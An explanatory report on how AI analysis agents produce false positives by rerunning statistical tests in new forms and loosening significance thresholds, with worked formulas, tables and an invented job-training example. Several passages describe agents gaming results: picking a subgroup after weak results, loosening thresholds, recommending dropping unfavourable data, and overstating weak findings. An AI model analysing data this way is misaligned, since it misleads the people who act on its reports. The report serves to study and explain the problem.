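# False positives when AI agents rerun statistical tests and loosen thresholds until a result is significant

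## What does a significance test promise, and what is a retry?

A significance test is a way to judge whether a pattern in data, such as a difference between two groups, is larger than chance alone would usually produce. Researchers use these tests to decide whether a drug works or a policy had an effect, and companies use them to choose between two versions of a product. By convention, most of them accept a 5% risk of finding an effect where none exists. The risk stays at 5% only if the analyst does not choose the analysis by its result, and this condition is easy to break.

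The condition matters more now that AI agents do much of the analysis. An agent can run a test, read the result and try a different test within minutes. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used agents that write and run code.

### The terms of a test

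This report uses an invented example throughout. A city holds a lottery that gives half of 2,000 unemployed adults a place in a job-training scheme. It records which of the 2,000 have a job six and twelve months later, then asks an AI agent whether the scheme raised employment. The true effect is exactly zero for every participant at both dates, so the records are *null data*, meaning that any significant finding in them is a mistake.

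The *null hypothesis* is the claim under test, usually that an effect is zero. Here it is that a place in the scheme makes no difference to a person's chance of having a job. Even if that is true, the two groups will differ a little, because the lottery will, by luck, put more of the employable people in one group. Suppose that after twelve months 61.8% of the trainees have jobs, compared with 60% of the others.

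*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) informally defines the *p-value* as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a data summary at least as extreme as the one observed. For a gap of 1.8 percentage points among 2,000 people, the p-value is about 0.41, which means that if the scheme does nothing, roughly 41 lotteries in 100 would still produce a gap at least that large in either direction. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, because the calculation assumes that it is true, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, which lists 25 common misreadings.

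The *significance level* is the cut-off, usually 0.05, at or below which analysts call a p-value significant. Greenland and colleagues stress that the cut-off is part of a study's design and should not change with the data, whereas the p-value is a result. A *false positive* is a significant result when there is no effect. The *false-positive rate* is the share of analyses that report an effect when there is none, and the *nominal level* is the rate the test is supposed to have.

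*Power* is the probability that a test gives a significant result when an effect of a stated size exists. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated an employment programme that also had 2,000 participants. Their test had 80% power if the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, and 99% power if it raised employment by 9.6 points. A study of this size will therefore miss many smaller effects. A weak result is ambiguous, so any analyst has a respectable reason to try again.

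A *95% confidence interval* is the range of effect sizes that the same test would not reject at the 5% level. For the gap above, it runs from about −2.5 to +6.1 points. Over many valid uses, 95% of such intervals contain the true effect. The interval excludes zero exactly when the p-value is below 0.05, so anything that distorts one also distorts the other.

Statisticians disagree about how much weight to give the 5% threshold. Wasserstein and Lazar warned against basing scientific or business decisions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold, and a 2019 editorial went further and recommended dropping the phrase "statistically significant". The American Statistical Association's *ASA President’s Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* responded that p-values and significance tests remain important tools when properly applied and interpreted.

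### Where the 5% comes from

When the null hypothesis is true and the test is valid, the p-value is *uniformly distributed*, meaning that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This follows from the definition of a p-value. If the city could redraw its lottery 10,000 times in a world where the scheme does nothing, and ranked the resulting gaps from largest to smallest, each gap's p-value would be its rank divided by 10,000. The gap ranked 500th would have a p-value of 0.05. If the scheme does nothing, the real lottery is one more draw from the same process, so its gap is equally likely to land at any rank. It has a 5% chance of landing in the top 500 and a 3% chance of landing in the top 300.

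In symbols, let T be the size of the gap and let G(t) be the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a gap of at least t. The p-value is G(T). It is at or below a cut-off α only when T reaches the value t* for which G(t*) = α, and by the definition of G that happens with probability α. Hence

Pr(p ≤ α) = α for every α between 0 and 1.

Greenland and colleagues point out a consequence that surprises many researchers. If a study of a true null hypothesis gives p = 0.03, a second, independent study has only a 3% chance of giving a p-value of 0.03 or less. (With counts of people, the chance is very close to 3% rather than exactly 3%.)

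The argument depends on the city computing the same gap in every redraw. If it instead computed several gaps each time and kept the most striking one, the kept gap would come from the front of the line far more than 5% of the time, and the error would grow with the number of gaps. Gunsilius and colleagues state this formally. If the analyst fixes an analysis q beforehand, then Pr(p ≤ α) ≤ α. If an agent selects q after looking at the data, the relevant probability is Pr(p ≤ α | the agent selected q), which is not guaranteed to stay below α. In their example, an agent studying a minimum-wage rise can look at teenagers or at adults. If it reports whichever group shows the larger response, its p-value is no longer valid, even though each test is correct by itself.

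Gunsilius and colleagues note that this can happen without bad faith, simply because someone revises an analysis after inspecting the results. According to Greenland and colleagues, every p-value assumes, among other things, that the results did not guide the choice of analysis. A small p-value may therefore mean that the null hypothesis is false or that somebody picked the analysis because its p-value was small, and a reader cannot tell which from the p-value alone.

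### How an analysis agent works

An *analysis agent* is a language model that writes and runs data-analysis code in a loop, reading each result before deciding its next step. The model only produces text. Gunsilius and colleagues explain that it becomes an agent when a surrounding program (the harness) lets it act. The model writes a request in a set format, such as one to run a script. The harness runs the script, adds the output to the text the model has received so far, and sends the longer text back.

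In a typical set-up, described in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding agent, a folder containing a dataset, a file with the research question and a description of the variables, a list of permitted software packages, and a page of instructions. The agent had to return an explanation and a number from 0 (a strong "No") to 100 (a strong "Yes"). The researchers instructed it to take account of statistical significance but did not specify the statistical model, the control variables or the number of tests.

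Given the job-training data, such an agent would open the files and read what each column means. It would write a script that compares employment in the two groups, run it, and read the output, which might be an error message or a table of estimates. Then it would either revise the script and run it again or write its report. When it writes a second script, the first p-value is already part of the text it is working from. An error message and a disappointing p-value both reach the model as output from a run that did not deliver what the user asked for, and the loop itself does not distinguish between them.

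This loop is sound in software work. Suppose an agent has to write a program that sorts lists, and it fails its tests nine times and passes on the tenth. The nine failures don't count against the tenth program, because the tests compare it with requirements that existed before the agent began. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that each failed test rules out wrong programs, so iteration narrows the field. A p-value doesn't rule out wrong answers in this way. Whether the scheme raised employment is the question being studied, so no requirement can specify the answer, and another analysis of the same 2,000 people adds no new facts about them. Fa and Culjak argue that further analysis tends to widen the set of plausible explanations, and that only new measurements can narrow it.

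In one experiment, two AI agents analyzed the same American health survey. One had instructions to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had instructions to find no relation. Both had to use defensible methods. The first reported a link (p = 0.0006), and the second reported none (p = 0.855). If two programs sort the same list differently, a good test will fail at least one of them, but nothing in the survey data ruled out either agent's result.

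An agent can also write a program that passes the tests it can see and fails on everything else, so careful developers hold some tests back. Machine learning researchers similarly use one set of data to guide the search and a separate set, used once, to measure the outcome. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* that the trouble with experiments is the lack of this separation. When an agent searches over a whole experiment, it uses the same outcomes to guide the search and then as evidence.

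### Three kinds of retry

A *retry* is another run of an analysis after an earlier one failed or gave a weak result, and the reason for rerunning it matters.

**Repairing code that crashed.** The script crashes because it refers to a column as "employed12" when the file has "employed_12". The agent corrects the name and reruns the script. It has learned nothing about the effect of the scheme, so the p-value is as valid as if the first script had worked. He and colleagues built their system to keep repairs separate from results in the same way. When a proposed program breaks the rules of its language or takes too long to compute, the system returns it to the model with the reason and does not evaluate it on the outcomes.

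A repair stops being harmless in a few situations. The user or the agent may count a null result as a failure. Under an instruction to "keep going until the analysis works", for example, p = 0.41 gets treated as a bug. The repair may also change the sample. If the script crashes on missing values and the agent deletes every person with a gap in their records, the comparison now covers different people. The agent may have had several other ways to handle the gaps, and if it picks one after seeing the estimate each gives, it is choosing by result, even if it calls the change a fix. A subtler problem is uneven checking. An agent that looks for coding errors only when the p-value is high will remove errors that hid an effect and keep those that created one, even if every correction is right. In all these cases, it helps to ask whether the agent would have made the same change if the p-value had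 been 0.01.

**Changing the specification after a weak result.** A *specification* is one complete set of analysis choices: outcome, sample, control variables, model and test. Changing it because of the estimate or p-value makes the next run an *outcome-dependent retry*. He and colleagues give the textbook case of an analyst who finds no overall effect for a migraine drug and then splits the data by age and sex until some subgroup shows one. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), an account of commercial agents that help staff compare versions of a product, records sessions in which the agent recommended removing readings from unfavourable days.

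Real cases can be harder to sort. Rewolinski and colleagues independently shuffled every column of a dataset on chimpanzees, which destroyed any relation between them, and asked an agent whether age, sex or help from another chimpanzee affects how fast the animals crack nuts. The agent began with a standard model for counts and replaced it because the counts varied far more than that model allows. This was a sound technical reason, unrelated to whether any effect was significant. In the new model, sex was significant (p = 0.012), while age (0.308) and help (0.144) were not. No effect was significant in a third model. The agent disclosed all of this and still answered with "a weak yes", 60 out of 100. The false positive came from basing the answer on the one significant result, not from changing the model.

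**Threshold loosening** means relaxing the significance threshold after seeing a weak result. The agent keeps the same analysis but might, for example, call p = 0.08 "significant at the 10% level" when the planned threshold was 5%. This needs no new code, but it invalidates the stated error rate, which depends on the threshold staying fixed.

### Four attempts at the job-training data

The invented agent's record might look like this. Effects are in percentage points of employment.

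| Attempt | Specification | Estimated effect | p-value | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employment at 12 months, all participants | +1.8 | 0.41 | Adds control variables |
| 2 | As 1, controlling for age, education and months out of work | +1.9 | 0.34 | Switches to the earlier date |
| 3 | As 2, employment at 6 months | +3.5 | 0.08 | Restricts the sample |
| 4 | As 3, participants under 30 only | +8.0 | 0.03 | Writes the report |

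Before attempt 1, the script crashed on the misspelt column name, and the agent fixed it. That retry was harmless, but the next three were all outcome-dependent. At attempt 3, the agent could have stopped and loosened the threshold to 10%. Instead it continued and reported: "Among participants under 30, the scheme raised employment at six months by 8 percentage points (p = 0.03, 95% confidence interval 0.7 to 15.3)."

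There is a decent argument for each step. Control variables reduce noise, the benefits of training may fade within a year, and young people may have the most to gain from it. The arithmetic is correct in every row. But if attempt 1 had given a p-value of 0.03, the agent would have stopped and written about all participants at twelve months, so chance in the lottery determined which question it reported on. The interval excludes zero, even though the true effect is zero.

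The city could expose the problem by running a second lottery with 2,000 new people and applying the script from attempt 4 unchanged. With no effect to find, that script would give a significant result about 5% of the time. Gunsilius and colleagues did much the same in their simulated employment programme. They took the programs that agents had settled on after an open-ended search and ran them on fresh data with no effect. The programs gave significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time. The agents' tests were sound and kept to their nominal level on new data. The 5% guarantee had failed because the agents used the same data to choose the test and to run it.

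## How fast do false positives grow when a test is rerun in new forms?

How fast false positives grow depends on how many analyses the agent is willing to try and how much those analyses differ. The growth is easiest to calculate when the tests are independent.

### Independent tests

Suppose the city ran k separate lotteries, each with its own participants, and the agent tested each of them once. If the scheme does nothing, each test has a probability α of a false positive and 1 − α of correctly finding nothing. Luck in one lottery has no bearing on luck in another, so the tests are *independent* and their probabilities multiply. All k tests correctly find nothing with probability (1 − α)^k. The chance of at least one false positive is the remainder:

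1 − (1 − α)^k

The *familywise error rate* is the chance of getting at least one false positive in a *family of tests*, the set of tests across which someone wants to control the error. With a 5% threshold, *Multiple t tests and Type I error*, a teaching text, gives a rate of 9.75% for two tests. The rate rises to 22.6% for five tests, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty. With fourteen or more tests, at least one false positive is more likely than not.

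The chance of at least one false positive also has a simple upper limit, kα, which is the sum of the separate chances for each test. The true chance cannot exceed this sum, because the sum double-counts cases in which two tests both give false positives. *Experimentwise Error Rate*, another teaching text, gives both figures for five tests: 22.6% from the formula and 25% from the limit. The limit holds whether or not the tests are independent, which is why the Bonferroni correction (dividing the threshold by the number of tests) relies on it. For twenty tests the limit reaches 100%, so it gives the city no useful information.

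### Retries on the same data

All four of the invented agent's attempts used the same lottery. If luck put more of the employable people in the training group, the gap at twelve months will be too large with or without control variables, and probably too large at six months as well. The results are therefore correlated. When attempt 1 gives no significant result, attempt 2 usually won't either, so it adds less to the risk of a false positive than an independent test at the 5% level would.

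Correlation between the tests' results reduces the chance of a false positive, but a moderate correlation reduces it very little. For two tests at the 5% level in a large sample, the chance of at least one false positive is 9.75% if their results are uncorrelated, about 9.1% if the correlation is 0.5, about 7.0% if it is 0.9, and 5% if the tests are identical.

An agent can easily get a nearly independent chance at a false positive by testing a subgroup. The correlation between a test on everyone and a test on one subgroup is roughly the square root of the subgroup's share of the sample. If 30% of the participants are under 30, the correlation for that subgroup is √0.3, or about 0.55. Everyone in attempt 4 was also in attempt 3, yet restricting the sample gave the agent most of the extra chance of a false positive that an independent test would have added.

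A theorem Zbyněk Šidák published in 1967 implies that, for two-sided tests in large samples, correlation between the tests can only lower the familywise rate. If the agent had fixed its four specifications beforehand, its risk of a false positive would be between 5% and 18.5%, the rate for four independent tests. Most of that risk would come from changing the date and sample, and almost none from adding control variables.

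### Why stopping early does not help

Under the null hypothesis, an agent that stops at its first significant result has the same false-positive rate as one that runs every test and picks the best result, even though stopping early seems more restrained.

Suppose an agent has a list of k specifications. Once the data exist, each specification has a p-value, whether or not anyone computes it. An agent that works down the list and stops at the first p-value of 0.05 or less will report a false positive if at least one p-value on the list is that small. An agent that runs the whole list and reports the smallest p-value will report a false positive in exactly the same cases, however the tests are correlated.

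*Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) concludes that the false-positive rate depends entirely on how many tests a researcher would have been willing to run, not on how many were actually run, and that finding a significant result early or late is mostly luck. An agent prepared to make ten independent tries has a false-positive rate of 40.1%, and about one in eight of its false positives will come on the first try. In those cases the log contains a single test and looks just like the log of an agent that would have stopped after one.

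The reported p-values do differ. With ten independent tries, 20% of the significant p-values from the agent that stops at its first significant result are 0.01 or lower, compared with 24% for the agent that picks the smallest p-value.

In practice, an agent rarely works from a fixed list of tests, because each result influences what it tries next. The family of tests then includes every specification the agent could have reached if the data had come out differently. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this a garden of forking paths. An agent that runs four tests may have had forty available, in which case k is 40 in the upper limit kα on the false positive rate.

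*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) argues that unrun or unreported tests should not count toward the error rate, because that rate belongs to the inference a researcher reports. On this view, someone who planned five rounds of testing but draws a conclusion from three should adjust for three. Hiding unfavourable results may mislead readers about the theory, but it does not change the error rate of the reported test.

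The disagreement is about which procedure to imagine repeating. If the city repeats only the script from attempt 4 on new lotteries, the false positive rate is 5%. If it repeats the whole job, from opening the files to writing the report, the familywise rate applies. A city that gives the agent one dataset after another and acts on its reports is repeating the whole job, so it needs to know the familywise rate.

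### Repeated looks at growing data

*Optional stopping* means repeating the same test as data come in and stopping once the result is significant. Suppose the city enrolled its 2,000 participants in ten groups of 200, and the agent reran attempt 1 after each group.

Each dataset would contain all the earlier ones, so the results would be correlated. The test statistic is essentially a sum of n people's contributions divided by the typical size of such a sum, which grows with √n. The sums after m people and after n people share their first m contributions, so the correlation between the two statistics is √(m/n). For a test run at the halfway point and another at the end, the correlation is √½, or about 0.71.

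Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and Beverley Rowe calculated the resulting false positive rates in 1969. Zhang's *Early Stopping of Clinical Trials* lists the rates for evenly spaced looks at the data as 8.3% for two looks, 14.2% for five and 19.3% for ten. The figures below for 20 and 100 looks come from the 1969 results, as reproduced in Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*.

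| Number of tests | Independent tests | Looks at growing data | Upper limit (kα) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8% | 8.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 14.2% | 25% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 19.3% | 50% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 24.8% | 100% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 37.4% | 100% |

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated a school trial with a significance test after every ten pupils per group, up to 1,000 per group. The false-positive rate was 19.5% after ten tests and 37.6% after a hundred.

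The false positive rate grows more slowly as looks are added, but it never stops growing. Zhang gives 53% for 1,000 looks and 100% for an unlimited number, so an analyst who can keep collecting data forever is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if there is no effect. This is easiest to see if the analyst looks only after 100 people, then 10,000, then 1,000,000, and so on. Each later dataset is 99% new, so its result has a correlation of just 0.1 with the one before. Every look therefore has close to an independent 5% chance of a false positive, and in an endless series of looks one is certain to occur.

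In simulations from *Always Valid Inference* (2015), stopping rules based on repeated testing produced more than twice the nominal false positive rate at 10,000 observations. The paper describes that sample size as quite common in online tests of two versions of a web page.

That certainty doesn't hold for an agent that reruns tests on a fixed dataset, because its thousandth specification may be almost a copy of its tenth. Its false positive rate depends on how varied its specifications are. No general formula gives that rate, so researchers use simulations to estimate it.

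### Simulated p-hacking

*P-hacking* means trying or altering analyses until one is significant, then reporting that one. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated experiments to test the effect of four choices that psychologists often leave open. The basic experiment had two groups of 20 people and no true effect. For each situation, the researchers generated 15,000 random samples and counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses was significant at the 5% level.

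| What the researcher leaves open | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Outcome: either of two measures (correlation 0.5), or their average | 9.5% |
| Sample size: 10 more people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Gender: ignore it, control for it, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| Groups: compare any two of three, or look for a trend across all three | 12.6% |
| Outcome and sample size | 14.4% |
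| Outcome, sample size and gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

None of these choices looks reckless, and none alone raises the false-positive rate above 13%, but together they multiply the number of possible analyses. Three ways to measure the outcome, two sample sizes, three ways to handle gender and four comparisons make 72. If these analyses were independent, the false-positive rate would be about 97%. The simulated rate is lower, at 60.7%, because the analyses are correlated. That is about the rate 18 independent tests would give, and it still means the researcher is more likely than not to find an effect that isn't there.

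Simmons and colleagues also simulated more frequent peeking. A researcher who starts with 10 people per group, tests again after each additional person per group and gives up at 50 will get a false positive 22% of the time. Starting with 20 per group lowers this to 16%.

Stefan and Schönbrodt compared 12 p-hacking strategies, again on data with no effect. Trying up to ten uncorrelated outcomes gave a false-positive rate of roughly 40%, as the formula predicts, and correlated outcomes gave a lower rate. Trying up to 12 rules for removing outliers gave almost 30%, and replacing a variable with its logarithm, square root or reciprocal gave more than 25%. Some strategies had much smaller effects. Switching between standard tests of the same difference gave about 7.5%, and trying several ways to cut a continuous variable into categories gave about 10%. Testing both halves of a single two-way split,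 such as men and women, gave slightly more than 10%, and further splits raised the rate quickly.

They single out transforming variables and choosing how to fill in missing values as strategies that do severe damage but get little attention. Filling in missing values matters most when many are missing. The methods fill gaps with values that fit trends already in the data, which can make a weak trend look stronger. An agent routinely makes both choices while preparing a dataset, often before it runs anything that looks like a test.

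Across the strategies, the false positive rate rose with the number of tests and with how much the data changed between them. Larger samples rarely lowered it, as expected, since each test has a 5% error rate under the null hypothesis whether the study has 200 participants or 2,000. Strategies added less when combined. Removing outliers added 10 percentage points on its own, but 3.5 points when it came after several other strategies.

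These figures depend on how much effort Stefan and Schönbrodt considered plausible for a person. They assumed that researchers do not automate the search, for instance with a script that loops through control variables, so their procedure tries only about 20 of the 1,024 possible combinations of ten control variables. An analysis agent can write that script in a few lines. Many of the extra combinations would be nearly identical, so the false positive rate would not rise in proportion, but the simulated rates are a poor guide to the highest rate an agent could reach.

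### How many significant findings are true?

The chance that a significant finding reflects a real effect depends on what share of the effects people test are real.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 effects, of which 100 are real, and each test has 80% power. If they test each effect once, they will detect 80 of the real ones. They will also get 45 false positives, which is 5% of the other 900. Of the 125 significant findings, 80 (64%) are true.

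Suppose they make ten independent tries at each effect. They will detect nearly all of the 100 real effects, since the chance of missing one ten times is negligible. But they will also get false positives for 361 (40.1%) of the 900 nonexistent effects. Only 100 of the 461 significant findings, or about 22%, are true. That is 20 more real effects and 316 more false positives than with one try each.

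Rerunning a test in new forms weakens the evidence that a significant result provides for a real effect. With one test, a significant result is 16 times as likely if the effect is real than if it is not (80% against 5%). With ten independent tries, at least one significant result is only about 2.5 times as likely (almost 100% against 40%), though the reported p-value may be 0.03 in both cases.

Ten independent tries are an extreme case. If correlation between the tries holds the false-positive rate to 20%, between 31% and 36% of significant findings are true. The proportion also depends on how many of the tested effects are real. If half are real, 94% of significant findings are true when each effect is tested once, and 71% are true when each gets ten independent tries. Repeated tries do the most damage when real effects are rare, as they are likely to be when an agent tests every subgroup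 in a file.

### Why selected estimates are too large

Searching also distorts the size of the reported effect. A result is significant at the 5% level only if the estimate is at least about 1.96 times its standard error (the typical size of its chance variation). In the job-training data, a simple comparison of all 2,000 participants has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so no estimate below 4.3 points can be significant. Among participants under 30, the standard error is about 3.7 points and the minimum is 7.3 points. If the scheme really raised young people's employment by 2 points, any significant positive estimate from that subgroup would be more than three times the true effect. The minimum is higher in smaller subgroups, so an agent that keeps dividing the sample will report larger and larger effects when it finds a significant result.

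Estimates can be exaggerated even when the threshold is sound. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* describes a simulated trial with up to ten looks at the data and a stricter threshold that kept the overall false-positive rate at 5%. The true effect was 0.35 standard deviations, but the average estimate among trials that reached significance was 0.53, about 50% larger. Trials tended to stop when chance had pushed the estimate up, so no later data could bring it back down.

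An agent can exaggerate an effect even without a significance threshold. If it makes ten independent estimates of effects that are all the same size and reports the largest, that estimate will be too high by about 1.5 standard errors on average. With a standard error of 2.2 points, this overstates the effect on employment by more than 3 points.

In Stefan and Schönbrodt's simulations, p-hacked estimates moved towards zero as the sample grew, though the false-positive rate hardly changed. With 200,000 participants instead of 2,000, the smallest significant difference in the whole sample would fall from 4.3 points to about 0.4. The agent would find a false effect just as often, but the city could see that it was too small to be worth paying for.

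## What changes when the agent loosens the threshold itself?

On its third attempt, the hypothetical agent could have called its p-value of 0.08 "significant at the 10% level" instead of narrowing the sample. The estimate and the p-value would have stayed the same, but the false-positive rate would have risen.

### Forms of loosening

An agent can loosen a threshold without openly raising the cut-off, for example by switching from a two-sided test to a one-sided test. A *two-sided test* counts a large gap in either direction as evidence against the null hypothesis. A *one-sided test* counts gaps in one direction only, so when the gap points that way, the p-value is halved, for example from 0.08 to 0.04. An agent can also drop a correction for multiple tests, or call p = 0.08 "marginal" and then write its conclusion as though the result had passed. Or it can state a decision rule in its plan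 and then judge the result by an easier one.

The table gives the false-positive rate for each move, assuming the scheme has no effect and the agent would make the move whenever the planned test isn't significant.

| Change after a weak result | Planned rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off moves from 0.05 to 0.10 | 5% | 10% |
| Two-sided test becomes one-sided, but only if the gap is positive | 5% | 7.5% |
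| Two-sided test becomes one-sided in whichever direction the gap points | 5% | 10% |
| Bonferroni correction for four independent tests disappears | 4.9% | 18.5% |
| Any p-value up to 0.15 counts as "marginal" support | 5% | 15% |
| "Significant at both six and twelve months" becomes "at either" (correlation 0.5) | 0.9% | 9.1% |

The 7.5% arises because a two-sided test at the 5% level allows 2.5% in each direction. The switch raises the positive side to 5% and leaves the negative side at 2.5%.

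Gene screens give an agent more room to loosen thresholds. A screen compares the activity of thousands of genes in two groups of samples and lists the genes that differ. Biologists usually set a minimum *fold change* (the ratio of a gene's average activity in one group to that in the other) and a limit on the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false entries among the genes listed. Raising that limit from 5% to 20% allows one false entry in five instead of one in twenty. Dropping the correction for multiple testing altogether is far worse, because a plain p-value cut-off of 0.05 lists about 1,000 genes in a screen of 20,000 with no real differences. The minimum fold change has no associated error rate, so nobody can tell from its value alone how many false entries lowering it would add.

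### The loosest acceptable threshold sets the rate

Suppose the agent tests at 0.05 and, if that fails, at 0.10. It will report an effect whenever p is at most 0.10, which has a 10% chance of happening under the null hypothesis. Testing at 0.05 first doesn't lower that chance. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2025) describes an epidemiologist who waits for her p-value and then claims significance at exactly that level. If she would do this for any value up to 0.10, her false-positive rate is 10%, even when she reports a level of 0.01.

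The false positive rate depends on the loosest threshold the agent would have accepted, which its log may not show. An agent that accepted p = 0.08 at the 10% level might have accepted p = 0.13 at the 15% level. The log also may not show how many times the agent would have been willing to retry.

Loosening the threshold is in one respect easier to undo than retrying, which distorts the p-value itself. If the report gives the p-value from the planned test, a reader can ignore the word "significant" and apply a 5% threshold. This doesn't work if the agent reports only whether the result was significant, or if, without saying so, it halved the p-value with a one-sided test or removed a correction.

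Loosening the threshold adds mostly false findings when real effects are rare. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 tested effects are real, and the tests have 80% power at the 5% level. Moving the threshold to 0.10 raises the power to about 88%. That gives about 88 true findings and 90 false ones, so the share that is true drops from 64% to 49%. Of the added findings, about 8 are true and 45 are false.

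Loosening the threshold with each retry produces more false positives than retrying alone. Suppose the agent makes four independent tries and raises the threshold each time, from 0.05 to 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. If there is no effect, the chance that all four tries find nothing is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80, or 58.1%. The false-positive rate is therefore 41.9%, compared with 18.5% if the threshold had stayed at 0.05. Nearly two thirds of the false positives come from the last two tries.

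If the agent reached 0.20 and then applied that threshold to its earlier tests as well, the false positive rate would rise further, to 59.0%, which is the chance that at least one of the four p-values is 0.20 or less. If the four tests use the same data, correlation between them lowers the 41.9% rate, but not below 20%, because the last test alone has a 20% chance of a false positive.

### How misleading is a level chosen afterwards?

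Statisticians write the significance level as α, and Chugg and colleagues cite a 1993 name for letting this level depend on the data, "the problem of roving alphas". In *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, Koning (2023) takes the actual chance of a false rejection (declaring the null hypothesis false when it is true), given that the analyst claimed a particular level, and divides it by that level. A ratio of 1 means the claimed level is accurate. Koning averages this ratio over the levels the analyst ends up claiming.

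Let A be the level claimed after seeing the data. The average simplifies to

expected ratio = average of (1/A if p ≤ A, and 0 otherwise), with the null hypothesis true.

Each false rejection thus counts for 20 if the analyst claims the 5% level and for 10 if she claims the 10% level. If the threshold is fixed in advance at 0.05, false rejections occur 5% of the time, so the expected ratio is 0.05 × 20 = 1. If it is fixed in advance at 0.10, the expected ratio is 0.10 × 10 = 1. In both cases, the level she claims matches the actual rate of false rejections.

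If the agent chooses between the 5% and 10% levels after seeing p, it claims the 5% level when p is at most 0.05. This happens 5% of the time and contributes 0.05 × 20 = 1. It claims the 10% level when p is between 0.05 and 0.10, which happens another 5% of the time and contributes 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The expected ratio is 1.5, so false rejections, averaged in this way, are one and a half times as common as the claimed levels allow.

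Hemerik and Koning (2024), in *Choosing alpha post hoc*, derive the general formula for two levels, a smaller one a₁ and a larger one a₂:

expected ratio = 1 + (a₂ − a₁)/a₂

The expected ratio for the levels 0.005 and 0.05 is 1.9. The total false-positive rate may still be 5%, as planned, but the analyst makes the stronger claim only when p is already below 0.005. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes the everyday version, in which people report whichever of the conventional levels 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 the result meets. The expected ratio for those three levels is 2.7. Hemerik and Koning show that the ratio is infinite if the analyst may claim any level, and so always claims the p-value itself.

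Koning defends the choice to average. A stricter standard would require the ratio to be at most 1 at every claimed level separately. But an analyst who plans to test at 1% and cautiously reports 2% whenever she rejects would fail that standard. If the null hypothesis is true, every claim she makes at the 2% level is false, although she is understating her evidence. Her average ratio is 0.5, which correctly reflects her caution. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) also allows that other definitions are possible, so 1.5 is only one reasonable measure of the distortion.

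*Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (Grünwald, 2022) describes the problem in terms of losses. In one example, a health authority can do nothing, vaccinate everyone over 60, vaccinate everyone over 40, or vaccinate the whole population. If the vaccine is not effective enough, the three programmes waste 20, 100 and 500 units, and the authority wants its average loss in that event to be at most 1 unit. A natural rule is to pick the largest programme for which the p-value times the potential loss is no more than 1, which gives thresholds of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002. The average loss is then 0.04 × 20 + 0.008 × 100 + 0.002 × 500, or 2.6 units. The authority exceeds its limit, even though it fixed the rule in advance and followed it honestly, because it used the p-value to decide how large a loss to risk.

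### E-values

An *e-value* measures evidence against a null hypothesis. It is never negative, and its average is at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. It resembles the payout on a one-dollar bet against the hypothesis, at odds that give the bettor no advantage if the hypothesis is true. A payout of twenty dollars would then be unlikely, so getting one is evidence that the hypothesis is false.

The standard example is a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the data under a specific alternative divided by its probability under the null hypothesis. Its average under the null hypothesis is the sum of each possible ratio times the null probability of the data that produce it. The null probabilities cancel, leaving the probabilities under the alternative, which sum to 1.

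A test based on an e-value E rejects at level α if E is at least 1/α, which is 20 for the 5% level and 10 for the 10% level. The proof that this works uses Markov's inequality and takes three steps.

1. Define a quantity M that equals 1/α when E ≥ 1/α, and 0 otherwise. M can never exceed E. In the first case E is at least 1/α, and in the second E is at least 0.
2. The average of M is therefore no larger than the average of E, which is at most 1 under the null hypothesis.
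3. The average of M is also Pr(E ≥ 1/α) × 1/α. Hence Pr(E ≥ 1/α) ≤ α.

Suppose the agent replaces α with a level A that it picks after seeing everything. Step 1 compares M with E in each dataset separately, so it still holds regardless of how the agent arrived at A. Step 2 follows as before, and the average of M is at most 1. This average is the expected ratio defined above, so the expected ratio cannot exceed 1, however the agent chooses A.

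The same argument fails for an ordinary p-value, because there M can never exceed 1/p, and the average of 1/p over all values of p between 0 and 1 is infinite. Koning also proves the converse, that a p-value keeps this guarantee under every possible choice of level only if 1/p is an e-value.

Suppose the agent wants to keep both the 5% and the 10% level open. It could fix in advance an e-value that equals 20 if p is at most 0.03, 10 if p is between 0.03 and 0.07, and 0 otherwise. This e-value is valid because its average is 0.03 × 20 + 0.04 × 10 = 1. The agent may then claim whichever level the data support, but the p-value cut-offs drop from 0.05 to 0.03 for the 5% level and from 0.10 to 0.07 for the 10% level. The p-value of 0.08 from attempt 3 meets neither cut-off.

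More flexible e-values have less power. Koning compares tests of whether a single measurement comes from a bell curve centred on 0 or on 1, with a standard deviation of 1. The ordinary test at the 5% level rejects once the likelihood ratio reaches about 3.14, while the e-value test rejects only once it reaches 20. If the true centre is 1, the higher threshold cuts the power from 26% to less than 1%. The loss is unusually large here because one measurement provides so little information. In a more typical setting, Grünwald finds that an e-value interval at the 95% level is about 1.4 times as wide as the standard one, even when the analyst has tuned it to the right sample size. For the job-training scheme, the interval at twelve months would run from about −4.2 to +7.8 points instead of −2.5 to +6.1. The city would need nearly twice as many participants to restore the original width.

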